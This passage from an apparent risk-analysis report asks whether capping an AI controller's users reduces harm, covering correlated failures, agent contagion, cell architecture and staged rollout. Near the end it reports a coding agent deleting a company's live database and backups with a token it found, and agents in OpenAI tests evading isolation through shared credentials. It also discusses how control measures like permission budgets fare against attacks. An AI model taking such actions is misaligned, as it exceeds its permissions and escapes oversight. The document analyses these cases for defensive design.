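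*When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* argues that a stronger reaction to concentrated losses isn't necessarily a bias. It compares 100 deaths at once with ten a year for ten years. People lose more years of life in the sudden disaster, because those who would have died in later years die at the start instead. But this difference doesn't support a cap. Failures in the running example come at random times, so dividing the users doesn't delay the average user's harm.

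People who would have refused to pay to prevent a large failure may therefore still be outraged at the operator after it happens. Survey answers alone don't show that the public wants a cap, but they also poorly predict how people will react if the single controller fails.

### Frequency-number lines

Some regulators have built catastrophe aversion into their rules whatever the surveys say. A frequency-number diagram shows how often accidents kill N or more people, for every value of N. The regulator draws a limit on the diagram, and a plant or tunnel fails the test if its curve rises above that limit anywhere. A common form of the limit is

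F(N) ≤ C / N^γ,

where F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths and C sets how strict the limit is. The limit is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and γ is the steepness of its downward slope. If γ is 1, accidents ten times as large must be ten times as rare. If γ is 2, they must be a hundred times as rare. A slope above 1 therefore expresses catastrophe aversion.

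The choice of slope can decide whether a regulator allows the single controller. If the line counts harmed users instead of deaths, with C at 10,000 and a slope of 1, it allows a million-user failure once a century and a 100,000-user failure once a decade. The single controller and the ten independent controllers are both on that line. If the slope rises to 2 and the limit for 100,000-user failures stays the same, the ten still pass, but the line allows a million-user failure only once in 1,000 years. The single controller exceeds that limit tenfold because it still fails once a century.

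Evans and Verlander showed in 1997 that judging options by such a line amounts to a minimax rule. Rheinberger and Treich explain that this rule ranks each option only by the point where its curve comes closest to the limit or exceeds it most. Suppose an operator with the single controller adds a second product that has a 9% yearly chance of harming 100,000 people. Failures of that size or larger now happen once a decade, which the slope-1 line still allows. Expected harm has risen from 10,000 to 19,000 people a year, yet the operator scores no worse on the test. *Relative Risk of High-Danger Industries in China from 2004 to 2016* repeats the criticism that these lines can lead to unreasonable decisions and inconsistent judgements of the same situation.

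Another criterion uses the whole distribution by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the expected number of deaths and comparing the total with a limit. With a multiple of two, the running example scores about 209,000 users for one controller and 73,000 for ten. The regulator still has to choose the multiple, just as it has to choose the slope of a line.

Several European countries use frequency-number lines. Italy applies two of them to road tunnels under a 2006 decree, as *Assessing Risk Acceptability and Tolerability in Italian Tunnels* describes. Risks above the upper line are intolerable, and risks below the lower line are acceptable. For accidents that kill at least one person, the lines are at probabilities of 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000. Regulators who use such lines usually discard the options that fail and then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. A steep line could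 therefore make a cap compulsory even if the cap would fail a cost-benefit test.

AI developers may not have set even one point on such a line. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that they state their risk tolerance in a form such as an X% chance of Y deaths or of a given amount of economic damage. One developer's framework scored 0% because it indicated no tolerance, and the evaluators found no evidence that the developer had consulted the public or regulators about its tolerance. A single figure would still not determine the slope, because a developer that accepts a 1% yearly chance of harming a million users hasn't said whether it would accept a 10% chance of harming 100,000.

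## Whether separate AI systems fail separately

Most of the calculations that favour a cap assume that the ten controllers fail independently, but real fleets sometimes fail all at once. On the night of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that some passengers spent up to 90 minutes inside because they couldn't open the doors or were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. The cause was still unknown nine days later. Each car carried only its own passengers, so one stopped car could do little harm, but that didn't help when over 100 stopped together.

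Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes several supposedly separate systems fail together. A cap on users doesn't remove such faults. Ten controllers that run the same model have the same blind spots. If the developer issues a faulty update, all ten may install it on the same night. They may also depend on one cloud provider, or hold credentials that open one another's accounts. The cause can also lie outside the systems. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes how Waymo's driverless cars ran out of charge over the Fourth of July holiday and blocked traffic in San Francisco. Each car had its own battery, but they were all working in the same city on the same holiday.

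### When half the risk is common

Suppose that in the running example one fault has a 0.5% chance each year of making all ten controllers fail. Each controller also has a 0.5025% chance of failing on its own, which keeps its total risk at 1%. Expected harm is still 10,000 users a year, but expected shortfall over the worst 1% of years changes:

- The common fault strikes in 0.5% of years and takes down all ten controllers. Those years contribute 0.005 × 10, or 0.05, to the average number of failures per year.
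- In another 0.11% of years, two or more controllers happen to fail separately. Those years contribute 0.0022.
- Years with exactly one failure fill the remaining 0.39% and contribute 0.0039.
- The total is 0.0561. Dividing by 0.01 gives 5.61 failures, or about 561,000 users.

The cap therefore cuts expected shortfall by 44%, compared with 86% when the controllers are independent. A million-user failure happens once in 200 years instead of once a century.

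| Yearly chance of the common fault | Expected shortfall, worst 1% of years | Chance of any failure in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144,000 users | 9.6% |
| 0.01% | 152,000 | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 226,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.5% | 561,000 | 5.4% |
| 0.9% | 910,000 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 1% |

Each controller's total risk is 1% in every row. The cap keeps about 90% of its benefit if a tenth of that risk is shared among controllers, and about 10% if nine tenths is shared. As the shared portion grows, it also becomes rarer for any controller to fail, because the controllers increasingly fail together.

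### Correlation and catastrophe

Bernard and colleagues prove that for two people whose individual risks stay fixed, a higher correlation between the risks and a more catastrophic distribution of deaths are the same thing. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two people's chances of dying, and π₂ the chance that both die. The expected value of any function f of the number of deaths is then

(1 − p₁ − p₂)f(0) + (p₁ + p₂)f(1) + π₂[f(0) − 2f(1) + f(2)].

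With p₁ and p₂ fixed, only π₂ can change. If f is concave, the expression in square brackets is zero or negative, so raising π₂ never raises the expected value, and the distribution becomes more catastrophic. The chance that both die depends in turn on the correlation ρ:

π₂ = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

So π₂ rises exactly when ρ rises. The variance does too, so for two people it is a reliable guide.

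The same formula applies to two controllers with 500,000 users each and a 1% yearly risk of failure. If they fail independently, both fail in 0.01% of years. With a correlation of 0.1, both fail in 0.109% of years, about 11 times as often. With a correlation of 0.5, both fail in 0.505% of years.

When failures are rare, operators gain little by looking for systems that tend to fail at different times rather than independently. Bernard and colleagues also derive the lowest possible correlation between two risks. If two controllers each have a 1% risk of failing, the lowest correlation is about −0.01, which means they never fail together. That is close to the zero correlation of independent failures.

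Correlations between pairs of controllers don't show how likely all ten are to fail together. Each pair has a 0.1% chance of failing together in a given year if one fault hits all ten controllers in 0.1% of years, or if a fault hits two controllers, picked at random, in 4.5% of years. If each controller's failure harms 100,000 people, the first fault harms a million people at once and the second harms 200,000.

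### A floor that more controllers can't lower

Nagaraj and Lee prove that adding agents can't remove a risk they all share. They assume that an agent's harm has two parts. One is a random part that is independent of other agents and averages μ. The other comes from a common shock, which happens with probability p and does an average of M harm to each agent. As the fleet grows, the independent parts average out. If s is the share of worst cases being counted and p is no larger than s, expected shortfall per agent settles at

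M × p/s + μ.

The expected loss is only Mp + μ. In the paper's example, the shock has a 3% chance (p) and does 1 unit of harm (M), and μ is 0.15. Expected shortfall over the worst 5% of cases settles at 0.75 however many agents there are, compared with an expected loss of 0.18.

Shared risk limits what a tighter cap can do. If half the risk in the running example is common to all controllers, the expected shortfall is 561,000 users with ten controllers and still about 503,000 with a million controllers that have one user each.

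Nagaraj and Lee reach a stricter conclusion about actions that nobody can undo, such as an irrevocable payment or the deletion of a company's only database. They suppose that a share g of the fleet is exposed to the common shock. During a shock, each exposed agent takes the catastrophic action with probability φ. At other times, and for unexposed agents, the probability is φ₀. If the action does θ units of harm and preventive measures remove a fraction c of the extra risk, expected shortfall per agent in a large fleet is

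θ[φ₀ + g(φ − φ₀)(1 − c)p/s].

The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula. With θ at 1, φ at 50%, φ₀ at 1% and the same 3% shock, the result is 0.304 if the whole fleet is exposed and nothing prevents the action. Halving the exposed share, or halving the extra risk by removing permissions, lowers it to 0.157. A cap reduces g only if the shock can't reach some of the controllers. If ten controllers all run the same vulnerable model, g stays at 1.

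Reviewing actions after they happen makes no difference in this model because Nagaraj and Lee assume that review comes too late. This result isn't evidence against human oversight in general, because they count requiring a person's approval before an action as prevention.

### Faults that spread from one agent to another

Some faults begin in a single agent and spread. To study these, Nagaraj and Lee assume that the compromise starts in one agent chosen at random, that agents have random links to one another, and that every link has the same independent chance of passing the compromise on. The key quantity, β, is the average number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises in turn. If β is below 1, outbreaks die out after a few agents. If it is above 1, an outbreak can reach a share S of the fleet, where

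S = 1 − e^(−βS).

When β is 2, S is about 80%. If the fleet is divided into m equal segments with no links between them, an outbreak with one starting point is limited to S/m of the fleet, or about 8% with ten segments. This result strictly applies to very large fleets, but simulations with 4,000 agents came close to it.

Dividing the fleet also reduces the expected harm from this kind of fault. The number of starting points stays the same, but each can reach only a tenth as many agents. At a β of 2, the average outbreak in a large fleet falls from about 64% of agents to 6.4%, including cases where the fault doesn't spread far.

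Attackers can get around the limit by starting in several segments at once. Breaking into three of ten segments gives them access to 3S/10 of the fleet, and breaking into all ten gives them the full S. Nagaraj and Lee expect AI to reduce the resources such attacks require. They argue that segments need separate credentials, identity systems and suppliers. They write that without separate credentials, segmentation is "close to no segmentation at all" against an attacker who can strike many targets.

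A compromised agent can also spread malicious instructions to other agents through messages and shared memory, as *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes. Nagaraj and Lee include this route in β, the average number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises. If each compromised agent breaks into an average of 0.8 others, outbreaks die out. If it also persuades an average of 0.4 others to take the harmful action, β rises to 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet.

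Adding the two numbers assumes that a persuaded agent can spread the compromise by both routes. If it can only pass on the message, outbreaks become large only when one of the two numbers exceeds 1 by itself. Under either assumption, a cap can fail to contain an outbreak spread by messages. If messages travel freely between segments and each compromised agent persuades more than one other on average, the outbreak can cross the whole fleet, however many segments there are.

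### Agents that react to one another

Running a different model in every controller wouldn't remove all shared failures either. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that have no model, tool or supplier in common but take cues from each other, as traders do when they copy the market. Each agent's harm is the sum of an independent part, which averages μ, and a fraction λ of the average harm done by the others. The average harm across the fleet is then μ/(1 − λ).

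A constant λ raises average harm but adds no risk of a common failure in a large fleet. That risk arises when λ rises for all agents at once. Suppose μ is 0.15 and λ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 in the 3% of periods when conditions are bad. Average harm in those periods is 0.375, compared with 0.167 in the rest. Expected shortfall over the worst 5% of periods is 0.292, well above the overall average of 0.173, and adding more agents doesn't reduce it.

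Dividing the agents into groups that ignore each other helps if the groups face bad conditions at different times. Even then, about a fifth of the gap between expected shortfall and the average remains with 16 groups. In a market-wide panic, all the groups would face bad conditions at the same time.

It is uncertain whether AI agents behave like this. Nagaraj and Lee cite a 2025 experiment in which Hansen and Lee gave language models a herding test that researchers had earlier given to finance professionals. The models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. But models told to maximise profit started to follow the crowd when that was profitable. No experiment has tested whether models follow the crowd more under stress, which is the assumption that produces the common failure.

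The numbers in all these examples are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee say estimating the real ones is largely an unsolved problem, because an operator may have seen one fleet-wide failure or none.

### What attackers and deployers have reason to do

A widely used model may also fail more often because attackers have more to gain from breaking it. Nagaraj and Lee model an attacker who can target either one agent or the AI model that the whole fleet runs on. The shared model is better defended, but the damage from breaking it grows with the number of agents, so above a certain fleet size it becomes the better target. A controller with a million users could then fail more often than one with 100,000, in which case a cap would lower expected harm. But this requires the smaller controllers to run different models. If ten controllers with 100,000 users each run the same model, attackers have just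 as much reason to target it.

A regulator also can't count on individual deployers to prevent enough failures. Nagaraj and Lee suppose that a failure at one firm can spread to others, and that each firm weighs the cost of prevention against its own expected losses, including those from failures that come back to it, but ignores the losses it causes elsewhere. The more firms it can affect, the further its prevention falls below the level that would be best for all of them. With three outgoing links and a contagion strength of 0.1 per link, the best level is roughly 30% above the level the firm chooses.

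Meetings between the firms wouldn't close this gap, because in the model each firm's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do. Nagaraj and Lee recommend either a compulsory minimum, set higher for firms that can affect many others, or cutting the links. Similar reasoning probably applies to the choice of AI model. A bank that switches from the most popular one bears the cost, but others get much of the benefit of a less concentrated market.

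### How often different models make the same mistakes

Engineers hoped to avoid shared software faults by having separate teams write the same program. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different programmers made equivalent mistakes on the hard parts of the problem.

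Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models tested on 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models tested on a different set of 12,032 questions, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

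Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the difference may be justified, since all the firms were filling the same job and some applicants may have suited it badly. Still, choosing among 20 models left the firms' decisions far from independent.

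More recent models show stronger correlations. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Five smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download, had an average correlation of 0.20. Frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as Google's Gemini models were with each other.

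Hossain and colleagues convert correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. In their main test, ten open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. For the ten controllers in the running example, the same formula gives the number of independent controllers whose yearly harm would vary as much as theirs. If half of each controller's risk is shared, the correlation is about 0.5 and the ten are equivalent to 1.8 independent controllers.

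The evidence that newer models err more alike is indirect, because both studies compared stronger models with weaker ones rather than following models over time. Stronger models also make fewer mistakes. Two open-weight judges that are each wrong 34% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20, are both wrong on about 16% of questions. Two frontier judges that are each wrong 8% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56, are both wrong on about 5%. Replacing weak models with strong ones can therefore make joint errors rarer even while they become a larger share of the remaining errors. Users benefit from having fewer joint errors, but the larger share means an operator gains less by dividing users among several strong models.

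Even a large number of models can all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only 2.1%. With just 17 such problems, the true ratio of the observed rate to the predicted rate could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 3.4. Even so, the result suggests that an operator who checks models two at a time will underestimate the chance that they all fail.

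Other models may not work as a safety check either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The best single model did better than the vote, at 90.5%.

The correlation between two models also depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, with 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which tested models on 62 tasks, found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while a group of other frontier models averaged 0.90. An operator therefore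 can't assume that two models that differ on one task will differ on another.

These studies measure wrong answers to individual questions, which aren't the same as failures that harm 100,000 users. Two models could misjudge the same rare question without causing a large failure in either controller. Models with very different errors could also go offline together because they run in the same data centre. The measurements are most relevant when the danger is a flaw in the models' judgement that affects many users in the same way.

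### How different the systems have to be

The controllers have to differ in whatever could cause the large failure. Separate credentials help against a thief, and separate data centres help against a power cut, even if all the controllers run the same model. If the main danger is a flaw in the model, only using different models will help, and even models from different companies may share the flaw.

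The least similar models in Hossain and colleagues' tests were frontier and open-weight models, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.07. Suppose the yearly failures of two controllers, each with 500,000 users and a 1% risk of failure, were correlated to a similar degree as model errors. Both would fail in the same year about once in 180 years at a correlation of 0.56, and about once in 1,260 years at 0.07. But the open-weight judges were right only 66% of the time, compared with 92% for the GPT, Claude and Grok group, so their independence could come with more frequent failures.

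How much common risk an operator can tolerate depends on why it wants the cap. With the moderately convex harm used earlier, the $2 million cap saves $11.4 million a year if the controllers are independent. If half of each controller's risk is common, the cap saves $5.8 million, while spending the same money on testing saves $6.3 million. The cap saves more than testing only if common faults make up less than about 45% of each controller's risk, but it covers its cost up to about 83%.

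For the planner who gives 1% weight to expected shortfall, the corresponding limits are about 55% and 89%. So in the running example, roughly half of each controller's risk must be specific to that controller before a cap is a better use of money than testing.

An operator can't easily tell whether it meets that condition. A shared fault with a 0.5% chance of occurring each year has a 95% chance of not occurring in ten years. Nagaraj and Lee recommend keeping a register of the models, prompts, tools and credentials that each agent depends on, which at least shows the known connections. But Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models, so a register would probably have listed them as coming from separate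 suppliers.

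## How limits on reach are built, and where they have held or failed

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has spent more than a decade dividing its services into parts, which it calls cells, so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) compares cells to the watertight compartments that stop a hole from flooding a ship.

### Cells in cloud computing

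A cell is a complete copy of a service, with its own servers and data. An operator who wants to build cells has to:

- Choose a key that divides the work naturally, such as the customer's ID. Customers in different cells should rarely need to interact, because every call between cells gives a fault a way to spread.
- Put a router in front of the cells, which reads the key on each request and sends the request to the right cell.
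- Set a maximum size for a cell and test it at that size. When the existing cells fill up, the operator adds another instead of enlarging them.
- Build a way to move customers between cells, since some will outgrow the one they started in.

Dividing a service into cells limits the size of the worst failure and may also reduce expected harm. AWS acknowledges that a system with n cells should have n times as many failures, each with 1/n of the impact, which would leave expected harm unchanged. But AWS argues that cells also fail less often and recover faster. If each cell had 20% fewer failures than the undivided service, and each failure were 25% shorter, customers would lose 40% less service time.

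AWS gives plausible reasons for this bonus. Engineers can test a small cell at full load, which would cost too much for the whole service. When a cell breaks, they have fewer machines to examine. But the guide offers no measurements, and AWS sells the servers that extra cells run on. Its reasons are also most convincing for faults caused by size. Engineers can overload a cell to find its breaking point, but no equivalent test reveals every request that a language model would misjudge. An AI operator should therefore expect less of a bonus when the main danger is a flaw in the model.

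AWS asks anyone considering cells whether they would rather have all their customers face a 5% failure rate or 5% of their customers face a 100% failure rate. The number of failed requests is the same, but cells tend to concentrate the failures on a few customers. If failures are brief and random, spreading them across all customers may be better, because a request and its retry will both fail only 1 time in 400, while retrying doesn't help a customer whose whole cell is down.

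Dividing a system into cells also leaves some parts shared. Every request passes through the router, so AWS calls it a single point of failure and advises keeping it as simple as possible. The router should also hold its own copy of the customer list, so it keeps working if the system that assigns customers to cells fails. Cells don't protect against the failure of something they share. In one of AWS's examples, the cells are spread over three groups of data centres, and losing one group cuts off a third of the customers.

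### Overlapping assignment

A method called shuffle sharding can reduce the number of customers cut off, without adding servers. AWS invented it while building a service that directs internet users to its customers' websites. Attackers often try to knock such services offline by flooding them with requests. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains the method using an example of eight servers.

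If eight servers share all the customers, one customer's harmful requests can bring down all eight, because each time a server fails, another takes over its work and fails too. Dividing the servers into four fixed pairs limits the damage to one pair, which serves a quarter of the customers.

Shuffle sharding still gives each customer two servers but uses every possible pair. Eight servers form 28 pairs (8 × 7 / 2). If a fault takes down one customer's pair, only customers with the same pair lose both servers. Of the other 27 pairs, 12 include one failed server and 15 include none.

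| Effect of losing two servers | Four fixed pairs | All 28 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who lose both of their servers | 25% | 3.6% |
| Customers who lose one of their servers | 0 | 42.9% |
| Customers who lose neither | 75% | 53.6% |

The average customer loses a quarter of their servers under both arrangements. Shuffle sharding helps because customers can usually manage with one server, provided their software tries the second when the first doesn't respond. It therefore lowers expected harm and limits the worst case. In the service AWS built, each website has four of 2,048 virtual servers, which gives about 730 billion combinations. No two websites share more than two servers.

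The method works for servers that stop responding, but it can backfire if a failed AI controller keeps acting. Suppose that in the running example each user relies on two of the ten controllers, which fail independently. If a failed controller stops responding and the other takes over, a user is harmed only when both fail. The chance of that is 0.01%, so expected harm falls from 10,000 users a year to 100. But if a failed controller deletes files or gives dangerous advice, a user is harmed when either one fails. The risk to each user rises to 1.99%, and expected harm rises to 19,900 users a year. A single failure then reaches 200,000 people, twice as many as under the original cap.

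### Staged rollout

Cells give operators a convenient way to release updates in stages. AWS updates one cell first, watches for problems and then continues in waves. If something goes wrong, it restores the old version before the fault reaches the remaining cells.

Suppose the 1% yearly risk in the running example comes entirely from faulty updates. The operator sends each update to one controller, then to three more, and finally to the other six. Assume that each of the first two waves exposes 90% of the faults that reach it. When an update is faulty, the expected number of users harmed is

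0.9 × 100,000 + 0.09 × 400,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 136,000.

Expected harm is therefore 1,360 users a year instead of 10,000. An update harms all one million users about once in 10,000 years. The earlier trial on 10,000 users had a lower expected harm of 1,090 users a year, but a fault reached all users ten times as often because there was only one checkpoint.

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows. The company released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent smaller files, which told the program what suspicious behaviour to look for, to all customers at once. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. An automatic check had missed the fault because the checking program also had a bug. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes.

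Those computers belonged to separate organisations with separate networks, but this separation didn't protect them because they all trusted one supplier. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of them first and waited for reports of crashes, the same fault would have hit roughly 85,000. The company later promised to release these files in stages too. Customers still waiting for a file have less protection against new attacks, so staged rollout lowers expected harm only if it prevents more damage from faulty updates than it causes by delaying good ones.

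An AI developer might similarly test a new model on a small group for weeks, then change its standing instructions or safety filters for everyone in a minute. A rollout policy that covers only new models would leave the same gap that CrowdStrike had.

Even a gradual rollout can miss a fault if nothing triggers it until later. In May 2025, Google installed new code in the system that checks requests to its cloud services, one region at a time. The code contained an error that appeared only when the system read a certain kind of policy, so the rollout didn't expose it. On 12 June, Google added a policy with blank fields, and its database copied the policy to every region within seconds. The checking system crashed worldwide, and many cloud services failed for hours. The regions had separate servers but shared the policy data. In its incident report, Google said that data copied to every region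 should also spread gradually, with time to check it.

### Numerical caps in law

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a cap on the size of drone fleets in Part 108, a draft rule for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. The rule would replace a patchwork of waivers and exemptions (DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework*, 2025). A company with a permit could fly up to 100 drones at once for package delivery, or 25 for farming, surveying or public services, according to DroneLife (2025). The rule wasn't final by 3 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that a White House office had been reviewing it since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December.

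The fleet limits apply to companies with permits, which are for less risky operations that the FAA thinks need less oversight. Permit holders can fly only over less densely populated areas. A company that wants to do more can apply for a certificate, which has its own rules. A delivery company that wants to operate more than 100 drones therefore has to accept closer supervision. Any reduction in expected harm would come from that supervision and from keeping drones away from crowds, not from the limit itself.

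The cap also applies to companies, not to the software that flies the drones. Ten companies could each fly the maximum of 100 drones with the same flight-control program, and a faulty update could ground or crash all 1,000. To guard against this, a regulator would have to count drones by software as well as by company. Public debate has centred on another part of the rule, which aircraft must give way to which. AirData says that more than half of the nearly 3,100 comments the FAA received were about this.

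Banking rules come closer to counting things that fail together. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, limits a bank's exposure to any one counterparty to 25% of its Tier 1 capital, the money that absorbs losses first. The committee wants a bank to survive the sudden failure of any single borrower or trading partner. The limit is 15% between the world's most important banks, because the failure of one could bring down others.

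A bank with $40 billion of Tier 1 capital can therefore have at most $10 billion at stake with one borrower. Suppose it wants to lend $50 billion, each borrower has an independent 1% yearly chance of defaulting, and a default loses the whole loan. The expected loss is $500 million a year whether the bank lends to one borrower or splits the money equally among five. But with one borrower, the bank has a 1% chance each year of losing all its capital, compared with about 1 in 20 million with five, because at least four would have to default in the same year. The limit reduces expected harm without changing expected credit losses, because it makes bank failure much less likely and a failure harms many people besides the bank's owners.

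Supervisors don't let a bank avoid the limit by lending to five subsidiaries of the same company. They treat borrowers as one if one of them controls the others or if one's failure would probably drag the others down. By the same principle, ten AI controllers that share credentials would count as one. But the banking test covers only links between particular borrowers, so two property developers wouldn't be combined merely because a housing crash would ruin both. Under a similar test for AI, two models from different companies could be counted separately even if they make the same mistakes.

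### A deleted database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms, along with the backups. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in a test environment when its login details didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

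PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also let its holder delete data. A token limited to web addresses would have prevented the deletion. Separate credentials for the test environment would have protected the live database, provided the agent couldn't find other credentials. Railway also kept the backups in the same volume as the database, so one command destroyed both. If the backups had been somewhere the token couldn't reach, PocketOS could have restored its data at once. Railway later recovered the data.

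The damage depended on how much the agent's credentials allowed it to destroy, so a cap on the number of customers it served wouldn't have helped. The agent had only one customer, PocketOS, whose own customers depended on the database.

### Limits that an agent can't change

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that operators should treat the model inside an agent as an untrusted component. Operating systems already treat programs this way, giving each one only the permissions it needs and checking every request before carrying it out. The check has to happen outside the model because the model may not follow an instruction such as "always ask before deleting".

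Deciding what to permit is harder for an agent than for a phone app, which has a fixed purpose and can ask for a fixed list of permissions. An agent gets each task in ordinary language, and the task may change while the agent works. Nobody yet has a reliable way to turn such a request into exact permissions.

Operators can layer several limits. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe starting with a sandbox, a sealed environment for running the agent's programs, and surrounding it with limits on files, network access, the rate of requests and spending. They note that the sandbox in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI, makes it acceptable to let the tool work without asking for approval. So a limit on damage can lead people to remove a check that made damage less likely. If the sandbox halved the harm from each mistake but working without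 approval tripled the number of mistakes, expected harm would rise by 50%.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a budget that follows a task as one agent passes it to another. Software outside the model sets the budget at the start, and the agents can't renegotiate it. The budget has ceilings on:

- how many times agents may pass the task on
- the total blast radius of their actions
- how many irreversible actions they may take
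- how sensitive the data they use may be
- how far they may combine actions across different areas
- how much computing they may pay for

Each resource, such as a folder or a database, has a blast-radius score between 0 and 1, which people assign in advance. An agent can reach only

permitted resources ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ ceiling − amount already spent},

where ∩ means that a resource r must be in both sets. Suppose an agent has permission to use a calendar scored at 0.1, a team's files at 0.3 and the customer database at 0.8. Its ceiling is 0.9, and it has already spent 0.2. With 0.7 left, it can reach the calendar and the files but not the database. It then passes part of the task to a second agent whose role covers the files and the database and whose ceiling is 0.5. The second agent inherits the 0.2 already spent and has 0.3 left, so it can reach only the files.

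Muruaga proves that what an agent can reach never grows as a task passes down a chain of agents. Each later agent gets only permissions that the previous agent had and that its own role allows, so it can't reach more resources. Its budget ceiling can't be higher and the amount already spent can't be lower, so it can't have more budget left. An attacker who takes over the fifth agent can therefore reach no more than they could have reached through the fourth.

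The theorem allows reach to stay the same at every step, and its guarantee depends on accurate scores. If someone gives the customer database a score of only 0.1, an agent with plenty of budget left can still destroy it. The theorem also compares each agent only with the one before it, so if an agent starts ten others in parallel, it doesn't limit their combined damage unless the software counts all ten against the same budget.

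Muruaga's system also forbids certain combinations of actions. For example, an agent that has read a confidential document can't then send an email outside the company, even if it has permission to do each separately. If an action's score for irreversibility, blast radius and data sensitivity is high enough, the agent needs an approval that is valid only for that exact action. If such a rule had applied to the token at PocketOS, it could have blocked the deletion until someone reviewed it.

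In tests, Muruaga inserted the attacker's chosen action directly into the agent's work, so the results didn't depend on whether the model would resist the attack. Without the system, 75% to 100% of attempts to send data to outsiders succeeded, depending on the setting, but none succeeded with it. The success rate also fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attempts to destroy data, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attempts to manipulate records such as calendars and scheduled payments. These limits therefore lower expected harm as well as reach, although agents also finished fewer legitimate tasks.

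Forbidding combinations of actions works less well when a single permitted action does the damage. In a separate set of 510 such attacks, 60.4% got through. The list of forbidden combinations also has to be complete. When Muruaga removed one pair from it, the success rate of data theft in another test rose from zero to 39.9%. All the tests used artificial tasks, and Muruaga designed the attacks meant to get around the system. One of them worked because the system keeps a separate record for each session, so an attacker can read a document in one session and send it in the next.

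### Stopping a fault that has already spread

Permissions don't stop an agent from passing bad information to others that are allowed to read it. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they held valid credentials for the same software store and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI stopped the experiments and wiped the store. Because the shared route was still there, newly started agents set up another exchange within two days, and about 1,200 of them used it.

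An operator who discovers a faulty agent can usually either stop only that agent, which does nothing about others that have already read its output, or stop every agent, including those doing useful work. Zhan and colleagues built Airlock to find and stop only the affected agents.

Software on each machine handles the agents' messages and actions and records which agent read what. When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock traces the records forward to find everything that used it, directly or through another agent. It can then apply a full or selective quarantine. Full quarantine pauses all the affected agents and blocks their output. Selective quarantine looks for the least disruptive set of restrictions that separates the affected agents from every action the operator wants to protect. It considers only restrictions that should take effect before the harmful action can happen.

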